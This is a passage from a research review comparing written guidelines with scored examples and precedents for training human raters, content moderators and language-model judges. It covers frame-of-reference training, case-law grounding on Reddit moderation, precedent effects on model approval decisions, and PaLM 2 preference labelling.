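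Parmar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, argue that these biases start in the instructions. They found that patterns in the instruction examples reappeared in what the workers wrote. Hypothetically, if three sample questions about a passage all begin with "How many", workers may pick up that wording along with the intended lesson about what makes a good question, and the dataset may end up with far more counting questions than its creators wanted.

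The study is limited evidence about judges because the crowd workers wrote items and did not grade them. A worker who imitates a sample question may still write a good one, and the harm appears only when hundreds of workers do the same, whereas a marker who imitates the score of a similar essay gets that essay wrong. The overlap between instructions and data could also arise partly because the task calls for certain questions. A dataset about arithmetic will contain "How many" whatever the examples look like. Still, the study is useful evidence, from real work rather than a laboratory, that people take more from an example than its author intended.

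Parmar and colleagues mention that some dataset builders have responded by giving workers as little information as possible, to leave more to their imagination. That makes sense when the aim is variety, but an expert who wants twenty markers to give the same essay the same score can't solve the problem by telling them less.

### Are essays like imaginary animals?

The results of the animal experiments may not apply to professional grading because the conditions were very different. The students practised for 40 trials and then made decisions in about two seconds, under instructions to be quick as well as accurate. An examiner may spend ten minutes on an essay and has often marked for years.

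Haste probably does not fully explain the effect. Allen still found it in people who slowed down to be accurate, and doctors who had to argue for alternatives showed it as much as those who gave a first impression. More practice may not remove it either. Allen suggests that similarity may become more important with practice, at least for some kinds of material. Kovacs and Ashby (2022) found that training on a rule did not make the abstract rule automatic, but seemed to tie a group of similar-looking stimuli to a particular movement. Pressing a key is very different from choosing a mark out of 50, so this finding only weakens the assumption that practice makes people rely more on the rule.

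The study of skin disorders partly answers the objection about realism, because its participants were doctors doing something close to their job. But diagnosing skin disorders is a visual task, as was classifying the drawn animals, and the effect vanished when Allen and Brooks described the animals in written lists of features instead. Anyone who wants to apply these findings to essays has to explain why the effect would occur with essays when it did not occur with written lists.

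One possible answer is that the lists were unusually hard to tell apart. Thibaut and Gelaes point out that the lists all used the same font and looked much the same. When the researchers cut their drawings into parts and scattered the parts around the screen, participants still did worse on the misleading animals, so the effect doesn't require a single coherent picture. It may only need details distinctive enough to remind people of a particular case. Many essays have such details, like an odd opening anecdote or a memorable mistake, while three-line science answers mostly don't. If that is right, the puddle markers are less likely to be misled by a similar past case than the essay markers, whose rules are also vaguer. But this is a guess from experiments with drawings, and the written lists are the only direct evidence here on text.

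## Rater training that pairs definitions with scored performances

The GCSE English examiners who received exemplar scripts with feedback marked no more accurately than those who didn't, perhaps because years of marking had already taught them the standard. Psychologists who study how managers rate employees often test people without such experience, such as students. One well-studied way to prepare these raters (the field's word for judges) is to give them definitions and scored examples together.

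Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a standard by pairing definitions with scored performances. According to *Beyond rating accuracy unpacking frame-of-reference assessor training effectiveness* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 because an older method, rater error training, had produced inconsistent results. The older method warned raters against common faults such as leniency (scoring people too high) and halo (letting a good impression of one quality raise the scores for others). But raters can avoid both faults without learning what the expert wants. For example, a lenient rater might take a point off everyone, including people who deserved their scores. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) had people rate videotaped performances in two jobs and found that training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy.

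### One practice rating

Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy*, describe a frame-of-reference session in which university students learned to score interviewers in role-plays on three dimensions: problem analysis, problem solution and sensitivity. The experimenter first defined each dimension and led a discussion of it, then read out an example of behaviour for each point on a five-point scale and explained why it belonged there. After a demonstration video, some students practised on further videos. These students learned the experts' scores, saw the behaviour that justified them and discussed the scores as a group.

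Suppose the trainers define sensitivity as "responds to the employee's concerns". Their example of a 5 is a manager who changes the plan after hearing about a problem at home, and their example of a 1 is a manager who talks over the employee. In the practice video, a manager smiles, asks about the employee's holiday, and then twice interrupts the employee's explanation for being late. One trainee gives a 4 because the manager was friendly. The experts gave a 2 because the manager never responded to the explanation.

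The trainee now knows that friendliness isn't enough. From the score alone, the trainee might have concluded, for instance, that the experts disapprove of small talk. A second trainee gives a 2, as the experts did, but only because the manager failed to issue a warning. Nobody would notice this mistake without asking for the trainee's reasons.

### How much the whole package helps

In *Rater training for performance appraisal*, Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) used a meta-analysis to review four kinds of training: rater error training, frame-of-reference training, training in the performance dimensions, and training in how to observe behaviour. They assessed how each kind affected halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated this work with over four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training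 is an effective way to make ratings more accurate.

How much training improves accuracy depends on how researchers measure it. Roch and colleagues found that behavioural accuracy and Borman's differential accuracy appeared to improve most. Behavioural accuracy concerns what raters noticed or remembered people doing. Borman's measure uses the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores across the people rated. The improvement in differential accuracy suggests that training helps raters tell better performances from worse ones, but a correlation provides little evidence about whether they become less lenient.

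Cesare and Dickinson's experiment provides evidence on leniency. They randomly assigned 99 students to no training, frame-of-reference training, or "cognitive modeling", which added to that training an expert who thought aloud while evaluating a performance. The next day, the students rated seven new videos. The experts' scores averaged 2.5 out of 5.

| | Session time without extra practice | Average points above the experts |
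|---|---|---|
| No training | 30 minutes | 0.6 |
| Frame-of-reference training | 3.5 hours | 0.3 |
| Cognitive modeling | About 4 hours | 0.3 |

The paper gives these gaps as 0.43, 0.18 and 0.20 because its analysis divides each difference by the square root of 2. The table shows them converted back to points on the rating scale. Frame-of-reference training reduced the average gap by about 0.8 of the standard deviation among raters in the same condition. This is a large effect, but the trained students also spent three more hours on the task.

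The benefit also varied greatly between performances. Untrained students scored the first and fourth interviewers about a point too high. Frame-of-reference training reduced the error for the fourth interviewer to 0.2 points but left the error for the first at about a point. An expert who checked these raters only on the fourth video would have thought the training had worked almost perfectly.

Training may also do less for people who already know the work. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* reports a randomised trial with 47 surgeons in which frame-of-reference training had no significant effect on assessments of suturing and knot-tying. Like the GCSE examiners, the surgeons may already have shared much of the standard, but a trial of this size could also miss a moderate benefit.

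### Which part does the work

A successful training session doesn't show whether the definitions, examples, practice or feedback made the difference. Hartog (1991), in *A systematic evaluation of the components of frame-of-reference training and their effects*, tried to find out by leaving out one component at a time in a study of 250 college students who rated videotaped lectures. Hartog concluded that when the training worked best, the benefit appeared to come from discussion combined with feedback on the experts' scores and reasons. But the results varied with the measure of accuracy, and no single component was best on every measure.

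Hartog assigned whole classes to the conditions, with only two classes in each, so a difference between conditions could partly reflect a difference between classes. The expert scores were also uncertain. Two panels of graduate students watched the same lectures and discussed their ratings until the members of each panel were within a point of each other. But the typical correlation between the two panels' scores across the 15 items for a lecture was only 0.54. Trainees who learned one panel's standard perfectly would still have often disagreed with the other panel.

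McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, used a more demanding control group than earlier studies, whose control groups made it too easy for training to look effective. They found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy and that feedback improved it further. The rest of the training content increased agreement among raters but not their accuracy. This would be expected if explaining the dimensions gives raters a shared interpretation that differs somewhat from the experts'.

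Cesare and Dickinson seem to have found the opposite. Training helped their students, but adding one or three rounds of practice and feedback did not significantly improve the accuracy of their ratings. Students with no extra rounds were closest to the experts, rating about 0.3 points too high, compared with 0.4 for the other two groups.

Looking at who received feedback makes the two studies easier to reconcile. In Cesare and Dickinson's experiment, untrained students who practised never learned the experts' scores. The outline of the procedure indicates that trained students received the experts' scores and reasons for the demonstration video, even if they did no further practice. The experiment therefore tested whether more feedback helped trained students after the first scored example, rather than comparing feedback with no feedback. With 33 students at each amount of practice, it would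 probably have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

The experts' scores and reasons are therefore the most plausible source of the training's benefit, but the evidence for this is not strong. It also doesn't show whether raters need to score an item themselves before seeing the expert's score. Feedback on a practice rating shows raters their own error as well as the expert's verdict, whereas an exemplar shows only the verdict. None of these studies directly tested whether twenty annotated exemplars work as well as twenty practice items with corrections, which would be useful to know for an expert with limited time.

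Students in the cognitive modeling group, who heard an expert reason aloud, were better than the other two groups at telling whether a behaviour had occurred in a video. But their ratings were no closer to the experts' than those of students with ordinary frame-of-reference training. Evidently, they could notice the right behaviour without knowing how many points it deserved. Cesare and Dickinson suggest that the expert's commentary may have overloaded the students.

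### An example beside every point on the scale

The scale in Cesare and Dickinson's experiment already included examples. It was what psychologists now call a behaviourally anchored rating scale, a type Smith and Kendall introduced in 1963. Each point has an "anchor", a short description of something a person at that level might do. To make the anchors clear, the developers collect examples of behaviour, and a second group of people sorts them back into the dimensions, a step called retranslation. The developers discard any example that people can't place consistently, such as an example of "sensitivity" that half the readers take for "problem solution".

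Unlike an examination exemplar, an anchor describes one act instead of a whole performance. Cesare and Dickinson's raters had to decide which anchor a person "could be expected to" match consistently. The experimenter warned them not to base a rating on a single behaviour just because it also appeared on the scale. Suppose the anchor for a 4 is "asks what caused the lateness before proposing a plan", and a manager in the video asks that question but ignores the answer. A rater who recognises the question may give a 4, although the manager's overall performance deserves a 2. *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* raises the same concern about anchors that closely match something the rater has seen. The error would resemble the one in the imaginary-animal experiments, where a close match to a past case led people to go against a rule they knew.

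Comparisons with simpler scales have given anchored scales only modest support. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, raters agreed slightly more and were slightly more confident with Smith and Kendall's anchored scale than with a plain numerical one. But with the numerical scale they were less lenient and distinguished better between the people they rated. The anchored scale came from another setting, so its new users hadn't helped to write it, and some of its examples may not have fitted their work. An expert who borrows an annotated rubric could have the same problem.

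Borman also found that the format of the scale affected accuracy, but the best format depended on the job. Many researchers concluded from comparisons like these that redesigning scales did little to improve ratings, and they turned to training instead. Others have since returned to scale design. In *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) proposed "frame-of-reference scales" as a new way to present the items that raters score. Developers of automatic graders make a similar choice when they put examples in a language model's rubric.

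### Expert examples against feedback for crowd workers

The closest comparison of examples with feedback comes from a task other than grading. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) trained crowd workers to answer difficult questions by searching the web. Each question typically needed several searches, and workers had to write down their steps as well as their answer.

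The researchers assigned workers to five conditions. A control group received no training. The others had two training tasks before up to five test questions:

- The "solution" group answered two extra questions without feedback.
- The "gold standard" group answered the same two questions and then saw the correct answers with an expert's step-by-step solutions.
- The "example" group only read the expert's solutions.
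- The "validation" group checked two solutions written by other workers.

| | Average accuracy of workers who finished | Training payment per worker | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | $0.00 | 38% |
| Solution | 55% | $2.43 | 19% |
| Gold standard | 52% | $2.44 | 19% |
| Example | 61% | $0.20 | 39% |
| Validation | 56% | $1.00 | 29% |

Workers who read examples did best, and on this measure they were the only group significantly more accurate than the untrained control group. The gold standard group saw the same solutions and also tried the questions, but was barely more accurate than the control group. Doroudi and colleagues didn't test the difference between these two trained groups, but at 9 points it is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Dropout probably doesn't explain it either, because the workers who stayed through the longer gold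 standard training were presumably more persistent, which should have raised that group's accuracy.

Doroudi and colleagues suspect that the gold standard workers looked only for what they had got wrong. Many wrong answers were intermediate ones, such as a story's title when the question asked for a further detail about the story. Workers who had received feedback made this mistake less often. But they did much worse than the control group, 26% against 43%, on the one question where the researchers had identified no tempting intermediate answer. They may have learned to avoid one error without studying the expert's strategy.

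Another explanation is that the two groups had different reasons to read. The example group received 10 cents for each solution and had to wait 30 seconds before moving on, while the gold standard group received nothing extra for reading and could skip ahead. The experiment therefore shows that this version of feedback worked badly. Doroudi and colleagues propose trying feedback that makes workers compare their approach with the expert's, which might do much better.

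Their second experiment suggests that examples need not come from experts. Workers who checked a short solution by another worker and then a longer one were as accurate on the test questions (59%) as workers who read expert examples. Among 34 workers who checked two fairly long solutions, accuracy was 69%, but the researchers chose this subgroup after the experiment. In the first experiment, solutions with wrong answers didn't seem clearly worse for training than correct ones.

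Doroudi and colleagues think checking a solution may help partly because the questions workers answer about it serve as a rubric for good work. If so, the workers who checked solutions learned from criteria as well as examples. A search solution can teach a useful method even if its final answer is wrong. Wrong answers are riskier in training judges, because the score is much of what a judge is supposed to learn from a scored exemplar.

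## Past decisions against written guidelines in content moderation

Moderators of a busy online forum leave a record of thousands of comments that they removed or kept, and most forums also have a page of rules. Someone judging a new comment on the moderators' behalf could read the rules or look up what the moderators did with similar comments. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first posted in 2023) compared these two kinds of guidance with both people and a language model.

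### Three steps to a verdict

First, software converts every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the 15 past comments whose embeddings are closest to that of the new comment. The judge then reads these cases and marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, and the judge doesn't have to explain why. Finally, the new comment automatically gets the most common verdict among the marked precedents. If two verdicts tie, it gets the verdict of the closest precedent. If the judge marked no precedents, it gets the verdict of the closest retrieved case.

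Suppose a comment in a gaming forum invites readers to join a chat server, and the judge marks five of the 15 cases as precedents. Moderators removed three of those, which were unprompted adverts, and kept two in which somebody had asked for the link. The new comment is therefore removed by three votes to two, even if the judge thinks it should stay. Chen and Zhang call such precedents "binding".

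They tested the procedure on two tasks. In one, judges decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit forums: r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The correct answer was the forum moderators' own decision. In the other task, judges rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the average rating, rounded to a whole number, from one of two groups of earlier raters. Both groups had seen toxic posts, but only one had been a target of them.

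The human judges were 35 Reddit users who frequented the forums and 60 crowd workers with matching experience of toxic posts. Each judged one batch of ten items, using either 15 retrieved cases or written guidelines. The guidelines were the forum's published rules or, for toxicity, rules adapted from the earlier raters' instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model several generations behind current models, also judged items under both conditions.

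The table shows how much more accurate judges were with cases than with guidelines, in percentage points. In the middle column, people saw the cases but gave their own verdict.

| Group | People, binding precedents | People, free verdict | Language model, binding precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, never a target | +16.7 | Not significant (p = 0.64) | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, target | +19.1 | Not significant (p = 0.36) | +20.8 |
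| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | Not significant (p = 0.46) | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | Not significant (p = 0.27) | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 | +10.6 (not significant) |

Binding precedents outperformed the guidelines in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 points for the model. The exception for both was r/AmItheAsshole.

Some of these gains come from very few comments. People judged three batches from r/AmItheAsshole, two from r/Games and one from r/Coronavirus, so the largest gain for human judges, 23.3 points on r/Coronavirus, is based on about ten comments. If three people judged that batch under each condition, as Chen and Zhang planned, the gain amounts to seven more correct verdicts out of 30. The exception, however, comes from the forum with the most comments.

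### When people could overrule the cases

The middle column gives final verdicts from the same participants as the first column. After marking the precedents, each participant gave their own verdict and was free to ignore them. These verdicts indicate whether showing a judge relevant examples is enough.

In the four groups where binding precedents helped, free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts from people who had read the guidelines. If participants had learned the standard from the 15 decided cases, their own verdicts should have improved too. Accuracy clearly improved only when a vote among the past decisions replaced the participant's opinion. For these groups, the experiment therefore supports calculating verdicts from past decisions much more strongly than it supports showing people examples. The result also fits the experiment with GCSE English examiners, who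 marked no more accurately after receiving exemplars.

Still, the free verdicts may have improved somewhat. Gains of 16 to 23 points were significant, with p-values between 0.010 and 0.045, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of ten points. Chen and Zhang also compared each kind of verdict with the guidelines but reported no test comparing the two kinds with each other.

The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where people who had seen the cases were 20.0 points more accurate than those with the guidelines when they decided freely (p = 0.020), but only 3.3 points more accurate when the vote determined the decision. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum's moderators tolerate ambiguity and lean toward leniency, which would leave less for precedents to clarify. That might explain a small gain from binding precedents, but it can't explain a large gain from the same cases without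 the vote. One untested possibility is that the comments that looked most alike there often deserved different verdicts, and people could tell when a resemblance was misleading.

Binding precedents can therefore make a judge's decisions worse or better, and it is hard to predict which. An expert with a record of decided cases could set some aside, have judges decide them with and without the remaining cases as precedents, and see which set of verdicts is closer to the record.

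### What "binding" means in court

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a judge in an American court starts from statutes or a constitution and then turns to precedents, which show how the law applies to particular facts. As precedents accumulate, they make the rule more specific. They also sometimes require the judge to follow a decision he or she disagrees with. When several readings fit the past cases equally well, the judge chooses among them on grounds such as justice or policy and gives reasons that later judges can use.

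Caputo connects Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, with Ronald Dworkin's view that judges interpret the law in light of principles. He connects case-based methods of guiding AI models with Cass Sunstein's view that law works by analogy from one case to another. Caputo discloses that, after writing the essay, he began collaborating with the University of Washington researchers behind the case-based work.

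Chen and Zhang's procedure leaves out much of this account. A lawyer who wants to set a precedent aside has to argue that the new case differs in a way that matters, whereas a participant only had to leave a button unclicked. Each precedent a participant marked counted as one vote, however weakly it resembled the new case. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that their version is simple and that a court would deliberate further when precedents conflict. Courts also use precedents to interpret rules, but the experiment gave each judge either precedents or rules, so its results can't show how well judges would do with both.

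Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested a combination of rules and cases on chatbots' own behaviour rather than on content moderation. Three models gave less harmful answers when their instructions contained short rules with illustrative cases than when they contained a long safety code. But the two sets of instructions differed in the length of the rules as well as in the cases, so the cases may not account for all of the improvement.

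### How much the judge adds to the vote

If the gain comes from a vote among past decisions, the judge's choice of precedents may hardly matter. One way to check is to skip that choice and decide by a vote over all the retrieved cases, a standard method called nearest-neighbour classification. Chen and Zhang plot this baseline next to their judges' accuracy, but they report no test of the difference.

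Their tie-breaking rule allows another check. To study smaller retrieval windows, they took the precedents that judges had marked among 15 cases and dropped those outside the closest ten, five, three or one. With a window of one, the judge has no influence, because the closest case decides the verdict whether or not the judge marked it. Accuracy at that window is therefore the accuracy of copying the most similar past decision.

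Chen and Zhang found no significant difference between consecutive window sizes, including one case and three. So the experiment does not clearly show that the judges did better than they would have by copying the nearest case. But the samples were small, and several gains too small to detect individually could add up to a real improvement by 15 cases.

Accuracy was erratic with small windows. It levelled off at about three cases for toxicity raters who had never been a target and at about five for r/Coronavirus, but was still improving at ten for r/Games. In two groups, accuracy dropped at some of the smallest sizes. This makes sense because with one or three cases, a single misleading resemblance can decide the verdict. Chen and Zhang advise against very small windows because someone using the method on new comments can't see where accuracy levels off.

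In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, sorted posts about hostility between men and women into four levels of risk. Their system describes each post in a fixed format and retrieves the 16 most similar posts from a library of 40,000 that moderators have labelled. It then chooses the risk level by a vote among the labels of the retrieved posts that are similar enough, with no model judging the post after retrieval.

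Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of posts deserving a label that receive it. Averaged over the four levels, the vote had a precision of 84.6% and a recall of 83.9%. A language model with the policy in its prompt and no examples scored only about 50% on each. Larger windows helped here too. Recall on safe posts was 76% with four voting cases and 88% with 16, while going from 16 to 24 made little difference.

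The company tested its own system on its own data, and 40,000 labelled posts contain far more of the moderators' judgments than a policy does. The comparison shows that a vote can work well without a judge when there are many past decisions, but an expert with twenty graded items has far fewer to draw on.

Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when the standard changes. New exemptions altered the correct labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in their dataset. After they updated the library, the vote was almost as accurate as before, with precision and recall both near 83%, while the model with a policy prompt fell to about 46%. But if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 posts in the library needed new labels. Changing a written policy takes only a few sentences, though the model evidently applied this one badly before and after the change.

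### Whether the guidelines produced the labels

Chen and Zhang drew the precedents and the test cases at random from the same labelled data, which gave precedents an advantage unrelated to their form. If a forum's moderators routinely remove jokes that no rule forbids, the precedents include removed jokes, and a judge who applies the rules perfectly is marked wrong for keeping similar jokes in the test.

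The advantage of precedents over written guidelines is clearest in the toxicity task. Chen and Zhang chose the two groups of raters because they tend to give different ratings, but wrote one set of guidelines for both. Like other criteria that name the right quality without setting the level for each score, these guidelines gave a judge no way to know that one group would rate a post 2 and the other 3. The precedents showed each group's ratings directly.

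The Reddit labels have a closer connection to written rules. They come from a dataset that Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) describe in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*. In one case, a moderator cited Rule 2, on civility, when removing a comment that called another user an idiot. But a citation doesn't prove that the rule led to the decision, because a moderator may decide to remove a comment and then look for the nearest rule. The forum has eight rules and none on harassment, so its moderators cite the civility rule for harassment too. Some comments may also have stayed up only because no moderator noticed them.

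Whether this advantage is unfair depends on what the expert wants. If the expert wants to predict what these moderators would do, their unwritten habits are part of the standard, and precedents convey them. But if the written policy is the standard and the past decisions are imperfect attempts to apply it, a judge who follows precedents will reproduce the moderators' mistakes and score well for doing so. Chen and Zhang's experiment measured only how well judges predicted the moderators' decisions.

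Part of GPT-4 Turbo's gain with precedents could come from voting. The model answered a separate question about each of the 15 cases and a vote combined the answers, whereas with guidelines it gave only one answer. Combining many answers removes some random error regardless of what the judge has read. A better comparison would have been to have the model apply the guidelines 15 times and take the majority verdict.

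### Written policy against past decisions in current models

Chen and Zhang did not test giving the model all the cases and letting it decide freely, because they could not fit everything into one prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts, and several 2026 papers have tried versions of this condition.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models either the written policy of the social network Bluesky, about 3,000 words in full, or around a hundred posts, most of which Bluesky's own service had labelled as violations. The researchers judged the 4,000 test posts themselves, under Bluesky's labels. Because the examples and the correct answers came from different people, the examples lacked the main advantage that precedents had in Chen and Zhang's experiment. They may even have been at a disadvantage, since the researchers found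 16% acceptable in a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations.

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, past decisions no longer had an advantage. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1. Fewer than 30 of these posts broke the rules, so a difference of 0.01 amounts to about one wrongly flagged post. The written policy generally improved the other models more consistently than examples did, and it was several times cheaper because the examples included images.

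Examples changed how strict some models were. With examples, Gemma 4, an openly available model from Google, caught 92% of the violations, but only 31% of the posts it flagged were real violations. With the policy, it caught 67% of the violations, and 42% of the posts it flagged were real violations.

Majumdar and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the examples. Posts typical of each kind of violation worked best. Choosing the posts most similar to the one under review, as Chen and Zhang did, worked much worse, and models flagged too many posts, especially as rude. A likely reason is that all the similar examples were violations. The prompt also contained ten safe posts, but the researchers did not choose these for similarity, so a harmless but blunt post would appear beside dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had acted against and no similar ones that it had left alone. Chen and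 Zhang retrieved both removed and kept comments. Anyone building a library of precedents should probably do the same, and record the close calls that turned out to be acceptable.

In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, on Reddit comments with and without past decisions. Both models read text but return a choice with a probability instead of a written answer. For each comment, they had to pick the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken. The table shows how often they chose correctly with the complete list of rules, and with the same list plus the five most similar past decisions.

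| Test | Jev, rules | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit test set, all communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents helped Jev on all three tests, so a model can benefit from them without a binding vote. They barely affected Laya on the Reddit tests. Neither model was impressive on the full Reddit test set, where answering "no rules broken" every time would be right for 50% of comments.

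Jev scored even higher on that test set, at 58.3%, when given precedents without the rules. But it could then choose only among rules that appeared in the retrieved cases. It recognised 90% of acceptable comments but named the right rule for only 26.5% of violations, compared with 43.9% when it had all the rules and the precedents. Most of the apparent gain came from having fewer rules it could wrongly apply to an acceptable comment. Mazzoni and Failla rightly base their main conclusion on comparisons that keep the list of answers the same.

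In another test on the Facebook policy, arbitrary codes replaced the names of the policies in the precedents. Jev still chose correctly for 52.5% of sentences, slightly more often than with the real names. It had neither the text nor the names of the policies, so it must have relied on which codes went with similar sentences, as a nearest-neighbour vote does, rather than applying the policies.

### The recorded decision and the facts of the case

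In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the facts of past cases from the decisions recorded for them, much as lawyers distinguish the facts of a precedent from its holding, the rule that later courts take from it. They had models decide refund and insurance requests under written policies, showing them three past cases and instructing them to apply the written criteria.

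In one request, a customer who has played a game for three hours wants a refund because an update removed its cooperative mode. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a recent Chinese model, never approved the request in six attempts when three nearly identical cases were marked "deny", but approved it all six times when the same cases were marked "approve". Across 65 borderline requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points.

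These precedents were supposed to be advisory, but the model followed them closely. As with the imaginary animals, the precedents had to strongly resemble the case being judged. In one experiment, the effect fell from 43 points to 9 when the precedents were near-copies of a different request under the same policy instead of the request being judged.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When shown cases without their decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 percentage points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that a request looks weaker next to stronger ones, as when a customer who played for three hours is compared with three who each played for one. The effect was about as large for requests that human annotators thought deserved approval, so DeepSeek was not simply correcting overgenerous decisions.

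DeepSeek approved 55% of requests with no precedents, 44% with three correctly decided approvals, and 29% with three correctly decided denials. An expert who adds a few sound precedents to a policy could therefore make a model stricter, even if all of them are approvals. These requests were close calls that the researchers selected because DeepSeek wavered on them. On requests outside that selection, where the precedents came from another request, the recorded decisions changed the approval rate by only about 4 percentage points.

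A record of past decisions will also contain mistakes. When Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored decisions at random, DeepSeek's verdicts shifted toward the errors by about 16 points. They then had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, and showed DeepSeek that decision instead of the stored one. This reduced the shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of their 70% target. The data were also compatible with no reduction. The checking model made mistakes too, and DeepSeek followed them.

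## Language models choosing the better response: instructions against demonstrations

Moderators decide whether a single comment may stay up, but companies that train chatbots more often need someone to pick the better of two responses to the same request. They collect thousands of these choices and train the chatbot to produce the kind of response that people prefer. Paying people to choose is expensive, so developers began asking language models to do it instead. For this task, a few-shot demonstration is a pair of responses with the better one marked.

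### Google's experiments with PaLM 2

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested written instructions and demonstrations on PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. PaLM 2 is long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it varied instructions and demonstrations separately.

The model chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, or the more helpful or more harmless of two chatbot replies. The researchers counted how often its choice matched a human annotator's. Models tend to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

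In the short instructions for summaries, the researchers told the model that it was an expert rater and asked it which summary was better. The detailed instructions also defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as guidelines for human annotators do. One demonstration contained a post about a broken friendship, two summaries of it and the number of the better one. The researchers picked the demonstrations by hand to cover a range of topics.

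| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, 1 demonstration | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short, 2 demonstrations | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, 1 demonstration | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed, 2 demonstrations | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, 8 demonstrations | 69.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

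On summaries, the detailed instructions raised agreement by 1.3 points, and adding one or two demonstrations removed most of that gain. With 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons per task, a difference of about a point could be chance, but the fall to 69.8% with eight demonstrations is too large to be chance.

Lee and colleagues checked whether they had chosen a bad demonstration. They ran the short summary prompt ten more times, each with a different randomly chosen demonstration, and the best run reached 76.1% agreement, the same as with no demonstration. If a random demonstration were as likely to raise agreement as to lower it, the chance that none of ten would raise it would be about one in a thousand. So a single demonstration probably lowered agreement slightly on this task, whichever one the model received.

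The researchers suggest that the model may already have understood what makes a summary good or a reply helpful, so demonstrations would be unhelpful or even distracting. This seems plausible for the small losses but less convincing for the loss of 7.6 points with eight demonstrations. They checked that all the prompts fitted within the model's length limit, but PaLM 2 may still have handled long prompts badly.

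There was also little room for improvement on summaries. Agreement between human annotators on this dataset was earlier estimated at 73% to 77%, and the best prompt reached 78.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the annotator had been confident, which are presumably easier to judge.

Demonstrations did not help even when they included reasons. Agreement was 78.0% with detailed instructions and a request to explain the choice before making it. With an added demonstration that scored each summary on each quality and explained the scores, agreement was 77.4%. With two, it was 76.8%.

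### Why demonstrations helped with harmlessness

Harmlessness was the exception. With the short instructions, two demonstrations raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. The model may have learned something about harm from them, but they may instead have clarified an ambiguous prompt. Lee and colleagues asked for the *more harmful* response and then ended the prompt with "Preferred Response=". A model could easily be unsure whether to name the more harmful response or the one a sensible person would prefer. Both demonstrations put the number of the harmful reply after "Preferred Response=", which showed the model which one to name.

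The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits another of their results. Demonstrations no longer helped with harmlessness when the model had detailed instructions and explained its reasoning first. Agreement was then 70.1% with no demonstrations and 69.2% with two.

Choosing between two responses also doesn't require knowing how good a response must be to earn each score, which is what examples seem best suited to show. A judge who would score both summaries two points higher than the expert would still pick the same winner. Demonstrations can then help only by showing which qualities count or what form the answer should take, and a model that has read many summaries probably knows fairly well which qualities count.

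### Hundreds of demonstrations

Later models accept much longer prompts than PaLM 2 did. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o up to 512 demonstrations. The model had to rate answers to school maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10, and each demonstration consisted of another problem, an answer, a rating and a reason for the rating.

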